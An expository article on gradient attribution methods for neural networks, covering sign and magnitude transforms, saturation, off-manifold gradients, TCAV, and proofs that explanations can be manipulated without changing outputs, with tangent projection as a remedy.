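# Gradient signs, modified gradients and the reliability of attributions away from the training data

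## Input gradients and the training distribution

Gradient attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a neural network, such as the score an image classifier gives to one kind of object. An attribution assigns each input feature, such as a pixel value, a number representing its part in that output. The simplest gradient attribution uses the entries of the input gradient as these numbers. The input gradient is the vector of rates at which the output changes as each input value changes, and software computes the whole vector in one backward pass through the network.

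*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed the gradient of a classifier's predicted probability as an explanation. It also gave the interpretation of signs that is still usual, in which a small increase in a feature raises the prediction if the feature's gradient entry is positive and lowers it if the entry is negative. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to deep image classifiers as the saliency map, a picture that is bright where the gradient is large. Its maps use absolute values and so discard the sign, but many later maps keep it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colouring, with red for features that raise the score and blue for features that lower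 it.

Gradient signs matter for audits as well as for maps. A regulator may want to know whether a higher age lowers an applicant's credit score, although *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) warns against accepting such explanations as proof of a fair decision, since they are easy to manipulate. Researchers who study the insides of language models also want to know which components make an answer more or less likely, and gradients let them estimate this for many components at once.

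An early success in chemistry shows the appeal of reading a gradient's sign as a forecast of the effect of adding a feature. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a compound causes mutations, describing each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures. Across 4,512 test compounds, gradients were positive for nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful, and negative for all five known to counteract harm. The one harmful substructure without a positive gradient hardly occurred in the training data. But a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and a molecule can only gain a whole substructure, so the sign of the derivative is not guaranteed to predict the effect of adding one.

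### The first-order approximation

The link between a gradient and a change in output is the first-order Taylor expansion. For an input x with n features and a change d,

f(x + d) = f(x) + g₁d₁ + … + gₙdₙ + R

Here gᵢ is the derivative of the output f with respect to feature i at x, dᵢ is the change in that feature, and R is a remainder. Where f is differentiable, R shrinks faster than the change, so for a small enough change the sum of gᵢdᵢ over all features determines whether the output rises or falls, unless that sum is zero. Koenen and Wright (2023) note in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that R is not guaranteed to stay small for larger changes.

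The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − 4x₁ + 3x₂ has output 3 and gradient (2, 3) at the point (3, 2). The gradient implies that raising x₁ by 0.1 should add about 0.2 to the output, and it adds 0.21. Lowering x₁ by 3, to zero, should subtract 6, but the output rises by 3 because the remainder R has grown to 9 and outweighs the linear term.

### Three meanings of "direction of influence"

For the same toy function, whether x₁ pushes the output up or down depends on how we interpret the question.

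The *local direction* is whether a very small increase in the feature raises or lowers the output. The sign of the gradient gives it exactly, and for x₁ it is upward. A *finite effect* is the change in output when the feature changes by a stated amount that is not small. Setting x₁ to zero has a finite effect of +3, although the gradient suggests a decrease. A *contribution* is the part of the output credited to the feature compared with a reference value, or baseline, that stands for its absence. x₁ contributes −3 against a baseline of 0 and +1 against a baseline of 2, where the output would be 2.

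None of these answers is mistaken. The trouble starts when someone computes the local direction and reports it as one of the others.

When several features contribute to an output, attribution also needs a rule for dividing the credit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, but the total to divide is only 1. Their method, integrated gradients, averages gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input and gives x₁ all the credit. A method from the economics of cost sharing gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

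### Saturation

A gradient can be zero for a feature that the output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-line network that computes f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the output is 1 and the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, yet setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1. This is called saturation, and it happens when a feature has already had its full effect, so small changes to it make no difference. The zero gradient correctly describes the function near x = 2 and is misleading only if it is taken to mean that x played no part in the output.

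Saturation can occur whether or not an input is familiar. The value 2, for example, could be the most common one in the training data. Saturation may even be a bigger problem for good models than for bad ones, because gradients can come close to zero when a function fits well, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out for text classifiers.

Baehrens and colleagues describe a related case, in which an input sits at the peak of a class's probability. The gradient is again zero, even though a move either way lowers the probability. They suggest looking at second derivatives, which at a peak show that the feature matters, but not in which direction. This doesn't work on the flat part of min(x, 1), where the second derivative is also zero.

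### Sensitivity and attribution

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Users of an explanation more often want attribution, which is how much each feature contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where C is the capital after ten years. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar returns more in the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000. The two measures rank the investments in opposite order, even though the model is linear and the inputs are ordinary.

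The second pair of numbers comes from multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature, a method known as gradient times input. (A variant multiplies by the sign of the feature only.) Its justification is the Taylor expansion again, this time with a change that takes every feature to zero. Setting d = −x and dropping the remainder gives

f(x) − f(0) ≈ x₁g₁ + … + xₙgₙ

So the products of gradient and input divide up only the difference between the output at x and the output at an all-zero input. The division is exact for a linear model, such as the one in the investment example. For a curved function, a product can have the wrong sign even for this comparison. In the toy example above, gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 3 × 2 = +6, but its contribution relative to zero is −3.

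Zero is also often an arbitrary baseline. If a model's output rises by 0.1 for each degree of temperature and the temperature is −5 °C, gradient times input gives −0.5. With the same temperature recorded in kelvins, as 268.15, it gives about +26.8, though the model's behaviour and gradient are the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows this effect in image networks. Adding a constant to every input, and adjusting the network to compensate, leaves the gradients unchanged but alters the maps from gradient times input. For images, zero usually means black. Koenen and Wright caution that a zero input need not be neutral and may lie outside the data.

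In 2017, Ancona and colleagues also found that all the gradient-based methods they tested on Inception V3, a large image classifier of the time, were poor at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the score. The predictions were more accurate on simpler networks.

### The data manifold

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Almost every such list looks like static, and the lists that look like photographs make up a tiny, highly structured part of the space. The *manifold hypothesis* holds that real data lie on or near a smooth surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, define the intrinsic dimension as the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface near any of its points. *Dimension-independent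 rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites an estimate of 25 to 40 for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

At each point the surface has a tangent space, the flat space that touches it there, as a sheet of card touches a ball. Small steps within the tangent space stay close to realistic data, such as a handwritten digit with a slightly thicker stroke. Steps at right angles to it lead away from the data. Because the surface curves, even a straight line between two real examples can leave it. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) gives the familiar example of two natural images whose pixel-by-pixel average is not a natural image.

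The hypothesis is an idealisation. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) supports it for images but calls it controversial even there. It fits text less well. Language models represent each token (a word or piece of a word) by a vector, its embedding. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the embeddings of four open models and rejected the hypothesis for all of them, because the number of dimensions varies from one token's neighbourhood to the next. An input can still leave the data, however, because a model's vocabulary is a finite list of vectors, and a small enough step away from any of them lands on something that is not a token.

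### Three ways of leaving the training distribution

**A shifted input** comes from a different distribution than the training data, such as a scan from a new type of machine. The whole explanation then concerns a region where training did little to constrain the network. In 2009, Baehrens and colleagues examined a simple case using a support vector machine, a classifier that in their version adds up bumps centred on training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps fade and the output returns to a constant. Beyond the outer edge of the positive examples, the output therefore falls with distance and the gradient points back towards them, although the probability of the positive class does not fall there. The gradient's sign correctly describes how the model's output changes, but not how the class probability changes. In a second model, a Gaussian process classifier, similarly misdirected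 gradients were too short to see on the plot. Their small size was a warning sign, and keeping only the signs of the gradients would have discarded that information.

Directions that lead away from the training data can be a problem even at an ordinary input. An input gradient has a separate entry for each pixel, but in real photographs one pixel rarely brightens while its neighbours stay fixed. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a gradient lies in the tangent space of the data manifold by dividing the length of its projection by its full length. A random direction scores about √(k/d) for a k-dimensional manifold in d dimensions, or 0.1 for their small digit images, where k is 10 and d is 1,024. On all six of their image datasets, the raw gradient scored above random but below the three other methods they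 tested, so much of a typical gradient described changes that the data do not contain. The score does not measure whether the gradient's signs match any observed effect.

An **artificial evaluation point** is an input that the attribution method constructs. For example, a researcher may measure a word's contribution by replacing it with a mask token, which gives the network an input that may be unlike any in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that when pixels are removed from an image, the score may drop because those pixels mattered, or only because the altered image is so unusual. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) adds that scores from such inputs partly reflect accidents like the random seed used in training.

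Constructed points also arise inside networks. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a short proof that the result can fall outside the natural range even when both activations are natural. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and so outside the disc.

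Moving an activation outside the natural distribution is not always harmful. Grant and colleagues point out that the displacement has no effect if the next layer's weights multiply it to zero. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) looked for cases where it does matter by checking whether successful interventions depended on later neurons being active outside their usual range. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% did. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task with one method, which searches for effective directions while excluding those most likely to carry the genuine signal. The check examines neurons one by one, so it can miss unusual combinations of individually normal values. Liu and Chen also planted hidden pathways in all these models and found that an activation's distance from natural ones was a poor guide to which interventions had used them.

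Any method meets the problem of shifted inputs as soon as a user supplies one. Exposure to the other two depends on how the method works:

| Family of methods | Where it evaluates the network | Off-data directions | Artificial evaluation points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | At the input | Yes | No |
| Gradient times input | At the input | Yes | No, but the implied comparison is with an all-zero input |
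| Gradients averaged over noisy copies or along a path | At constructed inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Tangent projection (removing the part of a gradient that points off the manifold) | At the input | Only through errors in the estimated manifold | No |
| Masking features | At the input and at masked copies | No derivative, but the masking step may leave the data | Yes |
| Activation patching | At a constructed activation | No derivative, but the replacement may leave the natural range | Yes |
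| Attribution patching (estimating activation patching from a gradient) | At an unpatched activation | Yes | No, but the effect it estimates belongs to one |

A method stays in the same row when it takes the sign, absolute value or square of a gradient, because the gradient is still computed at the same point and for the same directions, and these steps change only the resulting values.

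## Sign and magnitude transforms

Most gradient methods alter the gradient before displaying it. A sign transform uses the sign of either the gradient or the input and discards the corresponding size. A magnitude transform keeps a measure of the gradient's size without its sign. Gradient times input is neither kind of transform, but several sign transforms began as modifications of it.

A linear model with three features shows how far the results can differ. Let f(x) = 0.5x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₃ and let the input be (2, −0.5, 0). The gradient is (0.5, −3, 4) and the output is 2.5. The last column of the table ranks the features from highest score to lowest.

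| Transform | Formula | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw gradient) | gᵢ | 0.5 | −3 | 4 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Sign of gradient | sign(gᵢ) | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 and 3 tie, then 2 |
| Absolute value | abs(gᵢ) | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Square | gᵢ² | 0.25 | 9 | 16 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Gradient times input | xᵢgᵢ | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Gradient times sign of input | sign(xᵢ)gᵢ | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 2, 1, 3 |
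| Positive gradient times input | max(gᵢ, 0)xᵢ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, then 2 and 3 tie |

Feature 2 has a negative local direction, since raising it slightly lowers the output. But it contributes +1.5 against a zero baseline, because its value is below zero and resetting it to zero would lower the output from 2.5 to 1. A heat map of the gradient would colour this feature blue and a heat map of gradient times input would colour it red, and both would be correct. The model is linear, so neither curvature nor unfamiliar data causes the disagreement.

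### Signs, absolute values and squares

If each feature may move by at most a small amount ε, the output rises most when feature i moves by ε × sign(gᵢ), which adds 7.5ε in the example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) applied this formula to a classifier's error to build barely visible image changes that cause mistakes. The raw sign is crude as an explanation, because a gradient of 0.0001 gets the same score as a gradient of 4.

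*Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (2025) describes a stricter version that discards sizes from the start and carries only signs through the whole calculation. Its example is a formula that scores a 3 × 3 grid of numbers, in which the centre cell x₅ appears in the terms x₅ − x₅x₂. The derivative with respect to x₅ is therefore 1 − x₂, which is negative when x₂ = 2. If only the sign of x₂ is used, the derivative is a positive term plus a negative term of unknown size, so the method returns a question mark. Entries with a definite sign hold for all inputs with the same signs, whatever their size, whereas the sign of the ordinary gradient for x₅ would flip if x₂ fell below 1. In a large network almost every feature acts through both positive and negative weights, so most entries would probably be question marks.

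Simonyan and colleagues used the absolute value of the gradient in their saliency maps, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still defines saliency that way. The absolute value is suitable for finding where the model is sensitive, regardless of direction. *A matter of attitude* (2023) argues for keeping the sign when a classifier has several classes, because it separates pixels that support a class from pixels that mislead the network. On this view, the score should rise if a pixel with a positive gradient is made brighter or one with a negative gradient is made dimmer. The paper uses the same reasoning to interpret tests that paint pixels white or black, but painting a pixel white is a large change, so its effect can be the opposite of what the gradient's sign predicts.

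For a single derivative, squaring gives the same ranking as the absolute value but exaggerates the differences. In the table, feature 3 scores 8 times as much as feature 1 by absolute value and 64 times as much by square. The rankings can differ when a method adds up several derivatives. If one pixel has gradients (4, 0, 0) in its red, green and blue channels and another has (2, 2, 2), the second scores higher by absolute values, 6 to 4, and the first scores higher by squares, 16 to 12. Sums of squares are common for networks that process graphs, such as molecules, where each atom has a vector of features. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes the squared length of the gradient with respect to that vector as one of the earliest explanation scores for such networks.

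Squaring the gradient also prevents cancellation. Many methods average the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and if a feature's gradient is 3 on one copy and −3 on another, the average is zero while the average square is 9. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) recommends squared gradients partly for this reason. It adds that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had formally justified reading a negative gradient as a negative contribution. Some methods instead use the variance across the noisy copies, which measures how much the gradient varies, so a feature with a gradient of 3 on both copies scores zero even though it clearly matters.

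### Multiplying by the input

Magnitudes are no help to a chemist who wants to make a drug more soluble, because the chemist needs to know which atoms raise solubility and which lower it. Akita, Nakago and colleagues (2018), in *BayesGrad*, dealt with this by switching from the length of the gradient to a signed score,

(xᵢ − bᵢ) · gᵢ

where b is a baseline and both xᵢ and gᵢ are vectors belonging to atom i. With b = 0 this is gradient times input, which Shrikumar and colleagues had proposed in 2016. On a set of 1,127 compounds with measured solubility, the signs mostly agreed with textbook chemistry. In the examples shown, an amine group scored positive and benzene rings scored negative. The features here were learned vectors, in which zero has no obvious chemical meaning, and Akita and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of baseline is not trivial.

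According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), multiplying the gradient by the input can also make a map look less diffuse and address saturation. The benefit for saturation is doubtful when a feature's gradient is exactly zero, as in the min(x, 1) example, because the product is also zero.

Gradient times input remains in use for language models, often under another name. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it back through the network layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it passed forward. In a linear layer, unit i with activation zᵢ sends zᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j, so the basic rule is

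Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

where R is the relevance of a unit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that this rule is gradient times input in disguise. Suppose each Rⱼ equals zⱼgⱼ, with gⱼ the gradient at unit j. The zⱼ cancels, leaving Rᵢ = zᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, and by the chain rule that sum is the gradient at unit i. Computing the product directly also avoids dividing by zⱼ, which can be close to zero.

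*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) distinguishes the uses of signed relevance and sensitivity. In its tests on the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables, LRP is better suited to checking which variables a trained network relies on than to diagnosing how unstable the system is, which depends on how it responds to small changes.

### Passing back only positive gradients

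The transforms in the table act on the finished gradient. Another group of methods changes the backward pass that computes it. These methods intervene at the network's ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a is a unit's activation and r is the gradient arriving from the layer above, the rules are as follows:

| Method | Gradient r passes through the unit if |
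|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | a > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | a > 0 and r > 0 |
| Rectified Gradients | a × r > τ, for a chosen threshold τ |

In 2014, Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation, which blocks negative values in the backward pass. According to *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023), the usual reason for blocking them is that positive and negative gradients interfere with each other during backpropagation and make the map noisy. Rectified Gradients, introduced by Beomsu Kim and colleagues in 2019, generalises the idea. When its threshold τ is 0, its condition is the same as guided backpropagation's, and a higher threshold also removes small positive values. The method then multiplies the result by the input.

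Guided backpropagation and Rectified Gradients produce cleaner-looking maps, but the scores are no longer derivatives of the network's output, and even their signs can be wrong. Consider f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) at x = 1. For positive x this equals −x, so the true gradient is −1. On the backward pass, the first unit receives a gradient of +1 and the second receives −1. Guided backpropagation blocks the −1 and returns +1, which has the wrong sign. Rectified Gradients with τ = 0 gives the same result. The clipping also doesn't make every score in a map positive, because it happens inside the network and the surviving values still pass through first-layer weights that may be negative.

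### Brightness bias and the sign of the input

In an image where black is stored as 0, multiplying by the input gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever its gradient. Brocki and Chung (2020) tested the effect of this in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*. They placed a black square on a random half of 4,000 photographs and trained a classifier to detect the square, which it did with 99.8% accuracy. Rectified Gradients gave every pixel inside the square a score of exactly zero, even though only the square was relevant to the task. When Brocki and Chung removed the final multiplication by the input, the method highlighted the square.

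The same thing happened with dark sunglasses in photographs of faces, where the map highlighted the skin around the lenses. Rescaling pixel values to between −0.5 and 0.5, as many ImageNet classifiers do, only moves the blind spot from black to middle grey. Brocki and Chung illustrate this with a great grey owl, whose feathers partly vanish from the map.

Whether the zero attribution is an error depends on the baseline. Against a black baseline, a black square contributes nothing, because replacing black with black changes nothing. But a person who asks why the classifier detected a square has a different baseline in mind, the same photograph without the square.

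Taking only the sign of the input is meant to keep the useful part of the multiplication and lose the bias. Lee and Chang (2021), in *Attribution Mask*, called their version Gradient \* Sign-of-Input, or GxSI:

Aᵢ = sign(xᵢ) × gᵢ

As in gradient times input, a feature scores positively when its value and its gradient have the same sign, but the size of the score depends only on the gradient. A faint pixel can therefore score as highly as a bright one. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) ranks pixels by the same formula, which it calls signed input gradients.

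GxSI replaces the input by its sign, so its scores always have the same sign as those of gradient times input, even where that sign is wrong for the contribution. For x₁ in the curved toy function of the previous section, GxSI gives +2, although the contribution relative to zero is negative. Any advantage of GxSI over gradient times input must therefore come from how it ranks the inputs.

Lee and Chang tested that ranking on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They scaled each image's attributions to between 0 and 1, multiplied the image by them, and ran the classifier on the resulting masked image. They then repeated the procedure on the masked image. The classifier was 91.5% accurate on the original images. After two rounds, its accuracy was 98.2% with GxSI and 96.3% with gradient times input, but only 69.8% with guided backpropagation and 64.5% with positive gradients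 times input. After ten rounds, its accuracy had risen to 99.8% with GxSI but fallen to 63.6% with gradient times input.

Two choices in the experiment make these figures less impressive. Lee and Chang computed each mask from the gradient of the correct class, so the mask could add information about that class to the image. They also removed all bias terms (the constants that a network adds at each layer) from the classifier. In a ReLU network without biases, the products of gradient and input add up exactly to the output. When Lee and Chang put the biases back, GxSI lost its advantage. The classifier was then 92.6% accurate on unmasked images, but at most 80.0% accurate on images masked with GxSI and 83.1% on images masked with gradient times input.

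Gumpfer, Prim and colleagues (2023) developed a similar idea in *SIGNed explanations*, with experiments on image classifiers trained on objects and on scenes. Their method is called SIGN, and in the software it has an adjustable threshold μ:

Aᵢ = sign(xᵢ − μ) × gᵢ

With μ = 0 this is GxSI. The sign factor can also multiply the output of guided backpropagation or an average over noisy copies, and it can replace the input in the last step of LRP. The current package, which PyPI's *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations* page describes, offers the method for images and for time series. (PyPI is the public index of Python software.)

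### Zero inputs and shifted encodings

An input of zero has no natural sign, so its sign is set by convention. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, returns 0, so feature 3 in the opening example scores 0 and ranks last, although the output is more sensitive to it than to any other feature. If a program returned +1 for zero instead, feature 3 would score 4 and rank first.

Some programs need sign(0) to be non-zero. Practical versions of LRP add a small number, ε × sign(zⱼ), to the denominator zⱼ to keep it away from zero. If sign(0) were 0, nothing would be added when zⱼ is 0, and the division would still be impossible. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) therefore defines the sign of zero as +1 for this purpose.

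The PyTorch code in SignXAI, a software library that implements SIGN, uses PyTorch's own sign function, which returns 0 at zero, so an input exactly equal to μ gets a score of 0. With black stored as 0 and the default μ = 0, the brightness bias would remain for pure black. A pure black square would score 0, as it did under Rectified Gradients, while a pixel one shade brighter would get its full gradient as a score.

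A more general difficulty is that the sign of an input depends on how someone chose to store it. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* tested its constant shift on two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first takes pixels between 0 and 1, and the second takes the same pixels shifted to between −1 and 0. If w is the weight vector of a first-layer unit, b its bias and m the shift, then changing the bias to b − w·m cancels the shift:

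w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The raw gradient and guided backpropagation each give identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input does not. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* also uses a hand-drawn cat to construct a shift that makes the cat appear as the explanation of a digit.

The experiment did not include the sign of the input, but the effect of the shift on it is easy to calculate. A light grey pixel with value 0.7 and gradient 2 scores 1.4 under gradient times input and 2 under GxSI. In the shifted encoding the pixel has value −0.3, and the scores become −0.6 and −2. Every pixel between black and white changes sign in this way, although the picture and the network's behaviour stay the same.

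Shifting the threshold μ with the encoding can undo this. PyPI's *SIGNed explanations* page gives an example with digits stored between −1 and 0. A fully white stroke then has the value 0, so gradient times input would leave it blank. The example sets μ to −0.5, halfway between black and white, so that strokes get a sign of +1 and the background gets −1. With thresholds of 0.5 and −0.5, the grey pixel above would score +2 in both encodings.

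The user still has to choose μ, which serves as a baseline. The score is positive when, to first order, moving the feature from μ to its actual value raises the output. For handwritten digits, a sensible choice is the value midway between black and white. For photographs, it is common to subtract the average colour of the training data, as Lee and Chang did, so that zero means average brightness. Two nearly identical pixels on either side of the average then get scores of opposite sign and almost full size, whereas gradient times input would give both a score near zero.

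### Concept activation vectors

Counting signs can also summarise a model's behaviour over many inputs. The best-known example is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). TCAV is meant to answer questions such as whether stripes make an image classifier more likely to recognise a zebra.

The user collects images of stripes and a set of random images, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its weight vector v, which points towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector. For each zebra image, TCAV computes the directional derivative

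S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the vector of the image's activations at that layer and h is the rest of the network, from the activations to the zebra score. S(x) is positive if a tiny step in the direction of v raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose S(x) is +0.01 for 90 zebra images and −1 for the other 10. The TCAV score counts only the signs, so it is 0.9, which suggests that stripes strongly favour the zebra class. But the average of S(x) is (90 × 0.01 − 10 × 1) / 100 = −0.091, so taking the same small step along v for every image would lower the zebra score on average. Kim and colleagues noted that a different measure could take the sizes into account. They also repeat the procedure with many sets of random images to guard against chance results, but this checks whether the score is consistent, not whether the effects are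 large.

TCAV evaluates the gradient at activations from real images, so it avoids artificial evaluation points. The direction v is a bigger concern because it comes from a linear classifier trained to separate two sets of examples, so it need not match how activations change when stripes appear. Pahde and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Navigating Neural Space*.

TCAV can get the sign of a concept's effect wrong even in a layer with only two units. Let the activations be a₁ = t + n and a₂ = n, where t is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and n is unrelated background variation. Since a₁ − a₂ = t, a classifier can separate the examples perfectly with weights (1, −1), but the concept itself moves the activations along (1, 0). If the class score is 0.5a₁ + a₂, its derivative is −0.5 along the classifier's direction and +0.5 along the concept's. TCAV would therefore report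 a score of 0 when the correct score is 1.

Pahde and colleagues instead compute the direction from the covariance between each activation and the concept label. For a yes-or-no label, this direction points from the average activation without the concept to the average with it, which in the example is (1, 0). They also inserted concepts into images so that they could measure the true change in activations. Their directions matched that change better than classifier weights did. The correction depends on the background being unrelated to the concept. If most of the striped examples were also outdoor scenes, the difference in averages would include a component for being outdoors.

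Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, drop the assumption that one direction can represent a concept. They use a classifier with a curved boundary to find the region of activations where the concept is present, then report the share of a class's examples that fall inside it. This measure uses no gradients or sign counts, but it only captures how often the concept occurs with the class. A concept can be present in every zebra image without affecting the zebra score.

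## Proofs that the data do not fix the gradient

Suppose a model has two input features, and x₂ is 0 in every example it will ever meet. The functions

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 10x₂

then give the same output on every example, so no test on real data can tell them apart. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, −10). A heat map for f would leave the second feature blank, while a heat map for g would show it as the strongest influence, pushing the output down. Replacing −10 with +10 would reverse that sign, again without changing any output on the data.

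Both gradients are correct, since raising x₂ would lower the output of g and leave the output of f unchanged. But x₂ never changes in the data, so good performance on the data is no evidence for either value of the gradient's second entry. The data determine only the first entry, which describes movement along the line where the examples lie.

Gradient times input does not reveal the difference between the two gradients here, because x₂ = 0 makes the score for x₂ zero for both functions. If the constant feature were 1 instead of 0, and g were x₁ − 10(x₂ − 1), the two functions would still agree on all the data, but x₂ would score 0 for f and −10 for g.

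### Changing a model away from the data

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Near any point on the data manifold, we can choose coordinates so that s gives the position along the manifold and n₁, …, nₘ give the displacement away from it. If f is the model's output on the manifold, define

F(s, n) = f(s) + v₁n₁ + … + vₘnₘ

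Every n is zero on the data, so F equals f there. The derivative of F with respect to nᵢ is vᵢ, which can be any number and can vary along the manifold. The proof then blends these local formulas into one smooth function on the whole input space. In the toy example, s is x₁, n is x₂ and v is −10.

Because the manifold has so few dimensions, most of the gradient can be changed in this way. Anders and colleagues show that for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that agrees with the original on all the data and has a gradient close to the target. With suitable scaling, the mean squared error between this gradient and the target is at most d/D, where d is the dimension of the manifold and D is the number of input features. For a photograph with 150,528 values on a 40-dimensional manifold, this bound is about 0.0003. However, the scaling applies to coordinates aligned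 with the manifold, not to individual pixels. The gradient could not closely match a target that lies mostly along the manifold, because the data fix the part of the gradient in those directions.

The theorem also covers gradient times input and a basic form of LRP. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) lists similar manipulations of many other attribution methods, including some that use no gradients.

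Anders and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary bank whose lending model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. The bank can then add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. This changes the weights on gender, income and taxes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and a gradient-based explanation now makes gender look almost irrelevant. Subtracting the same quantity instead would give (0.9, −399.9, 1000), so both the signs and the sizes of the weights on income and taxes are arbitrary.

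Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers further to match the original network's outputs while producing attribution maps that look like the number 42. They tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. The new maps scored about 0.8 against the target on a measure of image similarity where 1 means identical, and the effect also appeared on test images. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10.

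The altered networks therefore matched the originals closely, whereas the theorem requires an exact match. Anders and colleagues also took absolute values before comparing maps, so their image experiments show that the sizes of attributions can change, but not their signs. The evidence about signs comes from the theorem and from examples like the bank.

### Tangent projection

The proof also suggests a remedy. If two models agree everywhere on the manifold, their outputs must change at the same rate along any path within it. The rate of change in a direction v is the dot product of v with the gradient, so for every tangent direction v,

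∇f · v = ∇F · v

The two gradients must therefore have the same component in the tangent space, and can differ only in the component at right angles to it. Tangent projection keeps the shared component and discards the rest. If q₁, …, q_d are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the tangent space, the projected gradient is

P∇f = (q₁ · ∇f)q₁ + … + (q_d · ∇f)q_d

In the toy example, the only tangent direction is (1, 0), and both functions have the projected gradient (1, 0). In the bank example, the original and altered models both have a projected gradient of about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), so the importance of gender is visible again.

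The original lending model did not use taxes, yet taxes now score 0.034 because a model that gave taxes some of the weight of income could make exactly the same decisions. Projection describes how the output varies across realistic applicants, and cannot show which of two perfectly correlated features the formula uses.

Projection can even reverse a correct sign. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and the model computes 2x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (2, −1), but its projection onto the direction in which both features rise together is (0.5, 0.5). The positive score for x₂ is correct if x₂ rises along with x₁, as it does in the data. But raising x₂ alone lowers the output, so someone who plans to change only x₂ needs the negative sign of the raw gradient.

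The method requires the tangent space, which for some data does not have to be estimated. For example, the four numbers that encode each letter of a DNA sequence always add up to 1, which gives the off-data direction exactly. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues estimated the tangent space by fitting a 30-dimensional plane to an image's nearest neighbours in the training set. This did not work for CIFAR-10, where the nearest neighbours of a photograph are not small variations of it.

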